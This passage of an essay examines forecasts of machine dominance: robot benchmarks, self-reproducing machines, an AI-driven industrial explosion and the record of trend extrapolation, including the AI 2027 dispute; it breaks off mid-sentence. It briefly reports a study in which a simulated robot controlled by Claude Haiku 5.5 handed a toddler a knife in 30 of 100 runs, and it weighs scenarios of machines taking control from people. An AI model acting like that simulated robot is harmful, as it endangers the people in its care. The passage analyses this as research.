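Forecasts of household robots have a longer record of failure. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects several. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Recent tests give better reasons for optimism than those forecasters had.

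In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it as the company's most capable model of its kind. DeepMind tried it on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

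凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. These details matter in a factory. If the 96% applies to single brackets, a robot that picks 1,000 in a shift makes 40 mistakes, and someone has to notice and correct each one. A robot that works much more slowly than a person may also be useless on the line.

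The same model did worse at some less repetitive tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Earlier models succeeded 29% of the time with the cup and never at the other two tasks.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested whether general-purpose language models could control a humanoid without special robot software. The ten tasks used a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

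GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Thirty of the 61 successes came from three tasks that it completed every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But the nine models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. Moravec's contrast between reasoning and manual work still fits these results, since the robot could add on an abacus but couldn't load laundry.

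Physical work also exposes mistakes that don't appear in conversation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models the same everyday situations twice, first as written questions and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models almost always responded safely to the written questions, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates can't be used to predict how often such accidents would happen in a home.

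Robots are nevertheless improving fast. The robotics research company Playground combines many tests in an index that compares each control system with the best one of October 2024. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leading system's odds of outscoring that one doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks from September 2026. By late November the odds were about 100 to 1. The two-year record is roughly exponential, but much of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Three months is too short to tell whether the faster growth is a new trend or a temporary burst.

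The choice between the two rates makes a large difference. In one set of tests on real robots, the best language model finishes a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing costs. Playground calculates that in another year the model would finish about nine-tenths of them at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the slower one. Even finishing nine-tenths would only show what the model can do, not how many employers had replaced anyone.

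Few humanoid robots are at work so far. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO, a logistics company, plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's robots into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed. Factories install that many ordinary industrial robots in less than a day. Simpler mobile machines are spreading faster. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) puts shipments of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24% in a year. Nearly half of them move goods.

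## How close are machines to building machines without people?

FANUC's robots can build more robots for weeks without anyone on the factory floor, but the factory gets its steel, chips and electricity from an economy that employs billions of people. The third step of the argument requires machines to manage without any of those people. A self-reproducing machine is one or more machines that can make a working copy of themselves from supplied materials. Engineers and mathematicians have studied the problem since the 1940s, but nobody has built one that starts from raw materials and needs no human help.

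### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing machines in 1948 and 1949. Such machines seemed impossible because of two objections. The first was that a machine can only make machines simpler than itself, as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. The second was that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

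Von Neumann's scheme has four components: a constructor that can build any machine whose description it reads, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a stored description of the other three. Reproduction takes three steps:

1. The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
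3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The endless regress disappears because the description doesn't have to describe itself. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that the machine translates its description to build the offspring and copies it to pass it on. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, though biologists discovered its structure only in 1953. Von Neumann's original version carried two copies of the instructions, but Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that one is logically enough.

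The scheme also answers the objection about simpler machines. If an accident changes the description, the offspring differs from its parent and passes the change on. Some changes could make the offspring more capable, so a line of machines can in principle evolve.

Von Neumann worked out the details on an imaginary checkerboard, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbors. In 1995 two programmers published the first complete working version, using slightly different rules, so self-reproduction is logically possible. Their machine covers 6,329 squares, its description takes up another 145,315, and it needs 63 billion steps to make a copy.

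The checkerboard model, however, leaves out mining and power generation. Von Neumann also sketched a physical machine, which floats in a "sea" of spare parts and tests one after another until it finds the part it needs. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, notes that this machine gets its parts free and that the parts are already fairly complex. If the parts are complex enough, reproduction becomes trivial, as it would be for a robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

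### Complexity, disorder and errors

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a measure that separates the fuse robot from more serious cases:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of its most complicated input

Complexity can mean the number of components, among other things. If the fuse robot has 1,000 components, its most complicated input is a robot with 999, and the ratio is barely above 1. Chirikjian suggests a ratio in the millions for a bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, and in the tens or hundreds for the physical machines that engineers have made. The gap would narrow if a machine could collect sand and ore and cast or print its own parts.

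The task is also harder when the parts are jumbled. Chirikjian measures this disorder with entropy, here the logarithm of the number of positions and orientations a part could have. Suppose a flat part can lie anywhere in a tray one meter square, and a robot must place it to the nearest millimeter and degree. There are 1,000 × 1,000 × 360, or 360 million, possibilities, so placing the part correctly takes about 28 bits of information. A square part takes two bits fewer because any of four orientations will do, and a round one takes more than eight fewer. Designers can therefore make self-reproduction easier by using symmetrical parts, as factories already do.

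Errors can build up over the generations as well. If each machine made its parts 0.1% larger than its own, the fiftieth generation would be 5% too large. Chirikjian suggests using symmetry as a check here too, since a part that should look the same after a half turn but doesn't must be defective. Machines could also compare their parts with an outside standard, but someone would have to supply it.

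### Closure and imports

Closure is the fraction of its own parts, materials and operations that a machine system can supply. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into matter, energy and information, because a factory that makes all its own parts still depends on outsiders if they supply its power or instructions.

A 100-ton plant that can make 90% of its own mass needs 10 tons of imports for each copy, so 100 tons of imports a year are enough for ten copies. At 99% closure, the same supply is enough for a hundred. The table starts with one plant and assumes that each plant can build one copy a year and that nobody stores unused imports.

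| Closure | Imports per copy | Most copies per year | Plants after 10 years | Plants after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10 | 76 | 176 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 100 | 428 | 1,428 |
| 100% | None | No limit | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

At 90% closure, the number of plants doubles each year for four years and then rises by ten a year. Raising closure to 99% adds three years of doubling before growth becomes linear. Growth stays exponential only if imports grow exponentially too, so the outside suppliers have to expand as fast as the machines.

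Measuring closure by mass also makes a system look more independent than it is. Computer chips weigh very little, so a plant could reach 99% closure without being able to make any of the chips that control it.

### The RepRap printer

The best-known attempt at a self-reproducing machine is RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer and others began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. They gave the design away so that owners could print parts for more printers. According to *RepRap Project*, on 29 May 2008 a model called Darwin finished printing a complete set of its own printable parts, which made up 48% of its parts, not counting fasteners. Sells describes in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* how people assembled the set into a working printer, which then made one of its own parts.

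The RepRap website gives a figure of 70% and says that future versions will make their own circuits, though not their chips. A later design, the Snappy, replaces belts and bearings with printed gears and prints 73% of its parts by volume. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is based on the number of parts and the second on their volume. They also depend on what counts as a raw material. In *RepRap* (2011), Jones and colleagues ask whether it should be a finished circuit board, a plain copper-clad board, or copper, glass and resin, which would leave the printer with far more to make.

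Jones and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 RepRap printers had appeared in two and a half years. Starting from one machine, the number would have doubled about every 11 weeks. But people assembled the printers, and ordinary factories supplied the motors and electronics.

The growth did not continue as the project had hoped. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction of printer owners print another printer, because a mass-produced one costs much less. A specialized factory can make a rod or a bearing more cheaply than a machine that must make everything. As long as such factories exist, owners have little reason to pay for a machine that can make most of its own parts.

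### The last few percent

NASA took closure seriously because a factory on the Moon would be 380,000 kilometers from its nearest supplier. The 1980 team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land there and spread outward. Robots would melt soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would separate it into useful elements. Other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make its own mass in new machinery every year.

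The report says that output could reach a million tons a year in ten years. Simple doubling would give 51,200 tons. The larger figure assumes that all the machines work together on each new unit, so that every unit starts helping sooner and the total grows about 2.7-fold each year. The ten years are working years, which the report's table equates with 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

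Earlier studies had estimated that certain kinds of space manufacturing could reach 90–96% closure, but those estimates did not cover plants that copied themselves. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamins" because the system needs only small amounts of them but can't make them. Typical examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Eliminating a vitamin requires adding machines to make it, and those machines have parts of their own. If making each part requires on average r additional parts elsewhere in the factory, the total is the original number multiplied by 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. A design with 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number of parts grows without limit.

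Chips raise this number sharply. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery writes that a modern chip foundry costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 different physical and chemical processes. Its most advanced machines have more than 100,000 parts each. Ellery considers a foundry completely infeasible as part of a self-reproducing system and has looked at vacuum tubes as a replacement for chips. But ENIAC, an early computer built from about 18,000 tubes, weighed some 30 tons and did about 5,000 additions a second, so a factory controlled by tubes would have to be much simpler to run than the one NASA designed.

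Supplying pure materials is similarly difficult. The NASA team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of the material it needs by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. Getting all of it would take 45 kilograms of soil for the lunar design, which uses only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms for machinery with the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses. The last tenth requires so much more soil because it contains the rare elements.

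Motors matter most to Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, because printers, lathes, pumps and mining robots all need them. His first design used printed plastic parts and wires that shorten when heated, but the rough printed layers caused too much friction. A metal version worked, though it could turn only about once a second because the wires had to cool. Ellery then moved on to a conventional electric motor, whose core is made of thin steel layers separated by insulation. The printer could make the steel layers only as a single piece joined by struts, and the struts would let unwanted currents flow through the core. People would still have to wind the wire and assemble the motor.

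Lunar soil contains too little of the rare elements that strong permanent magnets need, so Ellery plans to use electromagnets throughout. He concluded in 2016 that self-reproducing machines were within reach. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he calls the technology a near-term capability and considers whether other civilizations have already used it. His experiments support only the weaker conclusion that no known physical law prevents a machine from printing its own motors.

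Starting with low closure and raising it gradually may be more practical. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes a model in which people land 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and at first operate it by remote control. The equipment makes better equipment until the industry needs no further imports. By then it would have between 156 and 40,000 tons of machinery, depending on how fast it grew. The range is wide because small differences in growth rate compound, and nobody has measured the rate for a real lunar factory.

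### Robots in robot factories

On Earth, robots have been making robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 1970s Japanese government study of a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750, and which would eventually be able to reproduce itself. They also report that FANUC was about to open a robot factory near Lake Yamanaka, where it expected 100 people to produce about $70 million worth of equipment in the first year and 200 people to produce $300 million worth five years later. Cheaper robots would then make it worthwhile to automate more jobs, including jobs in robot factories.

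The newest plans involve humanoid robots. In February 2025 the American manufacturer Jabil agreed to build Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, and to test the new robots in its own factories. Their jobs were to include inspecting and sorting parts, gathering them into kits, carrying them to the line and putting together some subassemblies. The following month Figure, a Californian company, announced a plant that could build up to 12,000 humanoids a year and said its robots would help build others.

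These were plans from companies that sell or make robots, and they are weak evidence of how much work the robots have since taken over. The jobs are also mostly moving and preparing parts. Robot makers still buy chips, bearings and magnets from other companies, whose own factories need people.

### The industrial explosion

The world economy already reproduces itself. It makes all its own machines, including the ones that make other machines, and imports almost nothing except sunlight. Freitas and Gilbreath compare an industrial nation to a growing organism made up of people and machines. Full closure is therefore possible on a large enough scale, though they note that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. It is also uncertain when the system could run without people.

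In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that machines could build machines without people soon after AI can do all the mental work that people do. At first AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and the factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. That time would keep shrinking as technology improved, especially if machines learned to build things atom by atom. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

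Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar starting rate from official statistics. The US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Using the 2017 figures, Binder calculated that if robots did all the work, the industries' combined output could double roughly every year. With construction time included, doubling would still take well under two years.

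Most of the speed comes from reinvestment. Suppose an economy's machines produce goods worth as much as the machines themselves every year. If all those goods are more machines, the economy doubles in a year. If people consume four-fifths of them, as Binder says they do now, growth is at most 20%, and replacing worn-out machines takes up most of that. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. Robots would remove that limit. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

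An employer saves a great deal by replacing expensive labor. RepRap was held back by the lack of such an incentive, because the owner of a printer saves nothing by making parts that a factory sells more cheaply. An industrial explosion also wouldn't require any single factory to make everything, because factories could keep trading with one another.

### Supply chains, energy and the remaining human tasks

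Binder assumes that AI can already do any mental job as well as a person and that such an AI could also control robots. He acknowledges that current systems are not close to this. In robot tests in late 2026, models that could do arithmetic on an abacus could not load a washing machine, which gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. If manual skill lags behind reasoning by ten years, the explosion starts ten years later.

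The statistics he uses also describe the economy in broad categories, which can hide a bottleneck. In 1945 the inventor of the method, Wassily Leontief, predicted American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but he was forecasting an economy much like the one he had measured. An automated economy would need far more of some products that are now a minor expense, such as rare-earth magnets. China restricted exports of these magnets in April 2025, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, which uses them in its arms. Substitutes exist, such as the electromagnets in Ellery's motors, but changing a design and building new supply chains take time. Bottlenecks like this one are more likely to delay the growth than to prevent it.

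Energy supply would slow growth in the early years. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations are expensive and the industry is already large. He expects raw materials to be less of a problem. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect, and oil is the only resource he expects to run short. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

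The Earth sets a firmer limit on growth. Civilization now uses 20 trillion watts, according to Ellery, and the planet receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Thirteen doublings would bring our power use almost to that level, and the waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable well before then. An economy that doubled every year could therefore keep growing for about a decade, and one that doubled every week for only about three months. But ten doublings are a thousandfold increase, which leaves plenty of room for machines to take over production first.

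Some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This is the same calculation as for closure, with human labor as the import. At 95% closure, production can double a little over four times with a fixed workforce. Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before production reaches that limit.

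He may be right about growth, but the third step requires more than growth. Machines that do 95% of the work could multiply output many times and still stop if people refused to do the other 5%. That 5% could include repairing a chip foundry or restarting a power grid after a failure, jobs that are needed only occasionally but that the whole system depends on.

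## How far can a trend be trusted?

The second step of the argument for machine dominance is a forecast that machine ability and machine production will keep growing. Few people doubt that they will grow next year, but people disagree about how long the growth can stay exponential and what would follow if it did.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate r. After t years its size is:

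exponential: x = e^(rt)

S-curve: x = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

The S-curve is almost exponential while x is far below the ceiling, K, and it flattens as x gets close to K. The table uses a rate of 0.5, or growth of about 65% a year.

| Years | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 148 | 129 | 146 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 957 | 6,878 |

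After five years, the exponential and the lower S-curve differ by about 1%. Measurements of machine ability are much less accurate than that, so a forecaster with five years of data could not tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone where it was. Fifteen years later, the exponential would be 23 times as high as the S-curve.

One reason METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives for not fitting an S-curve to AI models' time horizons is that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and with only the early part of a curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

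*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve stops accelerating on 6 June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, already had a horizon three times that ceiling.

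The S-curve had fit the past data much more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favored it because the researchers had chosen the curve to minimize the same error they used to score it. They meant it to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to serve as a forecast, but it turned out to be at least as fragile itself. They also called continued exponential growth plausible.

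### One S-curve after another

Exponential growth can outlast any single technology if a new one takes off as the old one levels off. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, treats that steady growth as the combined effect of many innovations, each with its own S-curve.

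Ge and colleagues suggest that AI has progressed through technologies that multiply one another's effects, as reasoning multiplies the abilities of the underlying language model. By their calculation, each technology adds its full growth rate to the total in its early phase and almost nothing once it has leveled off. Four technologies that each contribute 10% a year would together produce growth of about 40% a year, falling to 30%, 20%, 10% and finally zero as they leveled off one by one.

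Growth from a fixed set of technologies therefore slows in stages. For growth to stay exponential, new breakthroughs have to arrive as fast as old ones run out, and each has to multiply ability by about as much as the last. Ge and colleagues estimated that the underlying models passed their fastest growth in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The record scores of November 2026 show no slowdown, but five months is too short to rule one out.

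Each new curve also needs funding. The cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Another 40 years at that rate would raise the cost from about $10 billion to about $10 trillion. Chip makers kept Moore's law going partly by using it to plan their research, but spending cannot grow faster than the world economy indefinitely. An economy run by robots might grow fast enough to pay for the factories, but then the second step of the argument would depend on the third, in which machines no longer need people.

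### Tests on past technologies

Researchers can test extrapolation by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from data up to some past date and comparing it with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used this method to compare six proposed laws of falling costs across 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each.

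The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two usually give similar answers because production also tends to grow exponentially. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that their errors also tend to be similar in size and in the same direction, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

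One law, which combined the other two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A more flexible formula can fit random fluctuations in the data and then project them into the future.

Even the better laws give less precise forecasts over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

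Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how such errors grow. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. Shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is:

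(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The fraction in front accounts for the added uncertainty from estimating the size of the shocks with a short record, and it is close to 1 when the record is long.

With 20 years of data, the second bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15 for a forecast 10 years ahead and 50 + 2,500/20 = 175 for one 50 years ahead. The squared error is almost 12 times as large at 50 years, so the typical error is about 3.4 times as large. These are errors in a logarithm, so they multiply or divide the forecast cost. If yearly shocks are about 15%, as they were for solar panels, the typical error is a factor of 1.8 after 10 years and a factor of 8 after 50.

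Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Doubling the squared errors raises the two factors to 2.4 and 19, if the correction still holds at 50 years. Their tests went only 20 years ahead, and most used just six data points for each forecast. Of the 66 technologies they started with, they kept only the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, so their results apply to technologies already known to be improving.

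When a forecast reaches further ahead than its data reach back, misjudging the average growth rate causes more error than random fluctuations do. METR's time horizons cover seven years, from 2019 to 2026, so a forecast for 2040 would depend mainly on a growth rate that nobody knows precisely. AI is also a fast-moving technology, and Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology's costs fall, the more erratically they tend to fall.

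Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, some made by experts and some based on Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

### The record of AI forecasts

AI forecasters long had a reputation for optimism. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Armstrong and Sotala later agreed with the researcher Katja Grace that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Most of the predictions did not extend a measured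 trend, so they are weak evidence about how well extrapolation works.

More recent forecasters have often been too cautious. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", who had unusually good records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events up to mid-2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%.

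The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed about 10,000. Across all the questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. A rule that assumed no change did just as well, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

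Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Many of them were young AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
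| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were fairly accurate about test scores and much less accurate about AI's effects on the world. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that explains only part of the error in the revenue forecasts. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting figure, the growth rates many respondents had in mind would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

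Another group of forecasters seem to have expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). If the chance were the same every year, that forecast would imply about a 7% chance by November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems. The early proof is evidence that the experts expected slower progress, but it does not refute a 60% forecast.

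Bolder predictions have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast built on a fitted curve. In its scenario, AI automates programming early in 2027, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. One of the models behind these dates extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder".

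The pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the models did not justify the dates. Much of the criticism concerned a curve steeper than an exponential, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time for all the doublings is:

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

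The horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at an hour or a second. A forecaster who assumes this curve has assumed most of the conclusion, because the models' present ability hardly affects the date.

The scenario's case for expecting the doublings to speed up is that someone who can manage a two-month project can usually manage a four-month one, so extra length may add less and less difficulty. Also, an AI that could do everything people do, however long it took, would have no finite horizon. These points make some acceleration plausible eventually, but they don't show that it has begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last.

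In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks, it might rise faster or slower. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far.

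The *AI 2027* forecasters replied to titotal that their model was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticize their reasoning. They also revised it. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response, accepts much of the criticism of the curve but defends the use of flawed models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different views of how closely a model should match past data. A model can match past data closely and still be wrong, as the four-hour ceiling showed. But a forecaster who departs from the data needs some other evidence for the curve, and the argument about long projects is too vague to give a number.

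In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in its scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. The group also acknowledged an error in its original graph of time horizons. Actual horizons grew at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace its model implied. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of in 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

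The main curve behind these forecasts has since become hard to extend. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the best models had nearly exhausted even its enlarged set of tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its series of published results ended in May 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project drew on other evidence, including revenue and how much AI speeds up people's work, and moved its expected dates slightly earlier.

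Errors in the measurements matter less than errors in the forecast's assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When horizons double every 131 days, a 20% reduction delays the date the trend reaches a given horizon by about six weeks. A mistake about the shape of the curve, or about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, can shift the predicted arrival of such a coder by years.

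### Predicting an event the curve does not measure

Extending METR's curve by two doublings means predicting that models' horizon will grow from 60 hours to 240. METR could check this forecast in about nine months if it had suitable tasks. The record of recent years suggests that such forecasts are often roughly right and as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

Predicting machine dominance is different, because no point on the curve represents dominance. A forecaster needs a separate argument that a certain level of ability brings control. Moravec's hardware forecasts were fairly accurate, but he was wrong to expect thinking machines to arrive with the hardware. Someone in 1850 could have extended the growth curves of the American and British economies to predict that the American one would soon be larger, as it was by the 1880s, but not to predict whether Americans would govern Britain.

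With exponential growth, a few more doublings make up for even a large mistake about how much ability machines need, so this gap matters little if ability alone is enough to bring about the predicted event. That assumption is reasonable for automating programming, since programmers spend much of their time on tasks like the ones METR uses. It is less reasonable for control, which also depends on which decisions people hand over to machines and can take back.

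Accuracy on short-term forecasts is also a poor guide to who is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A trend in how much control machines have would be better evidence. One way to measure it would be to count, over several decades, the decisions that people have handed to machines and can no longer reverse, but nobody has kept such a count.

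## How does the choice of trends shape the forecast?

Studies that test extrapolation measure how well a given series' past predicts its future. Someone forecasting machine dominance first has to decide which of thousands of series to extend. Cherry-picking, which means choosing data that favor a conclusion and leaving out comparable data that don't, can happen without dishonesty. People write about fast-growing technologies and forget the others, so a forecaster who collects well-known examples will end up with a biased list.

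### The steepest of 20 trends

A writer who reports only the fastest-growing technologies can mistake noise for a trend. Suppose none of 20 technologies is really improving. Each will still appear to grow or shrink a little, because short records contain errors and lucky years. If the measured growth rates follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about two-thirds of them will fall between −10% and 10% a year. The highest will be about 19% a year on average, fast enough to double a quantity every four years. A writer who reports only the top three will show average growth of about 15%, all of it noise. Searching more technologies makes the apparent trend steeper, since the highest rate among 100 of them will be about 25% on average.

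In reality some technologies do improve faster than others, so a steep trend usually combines real growth with luck. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the real part is:

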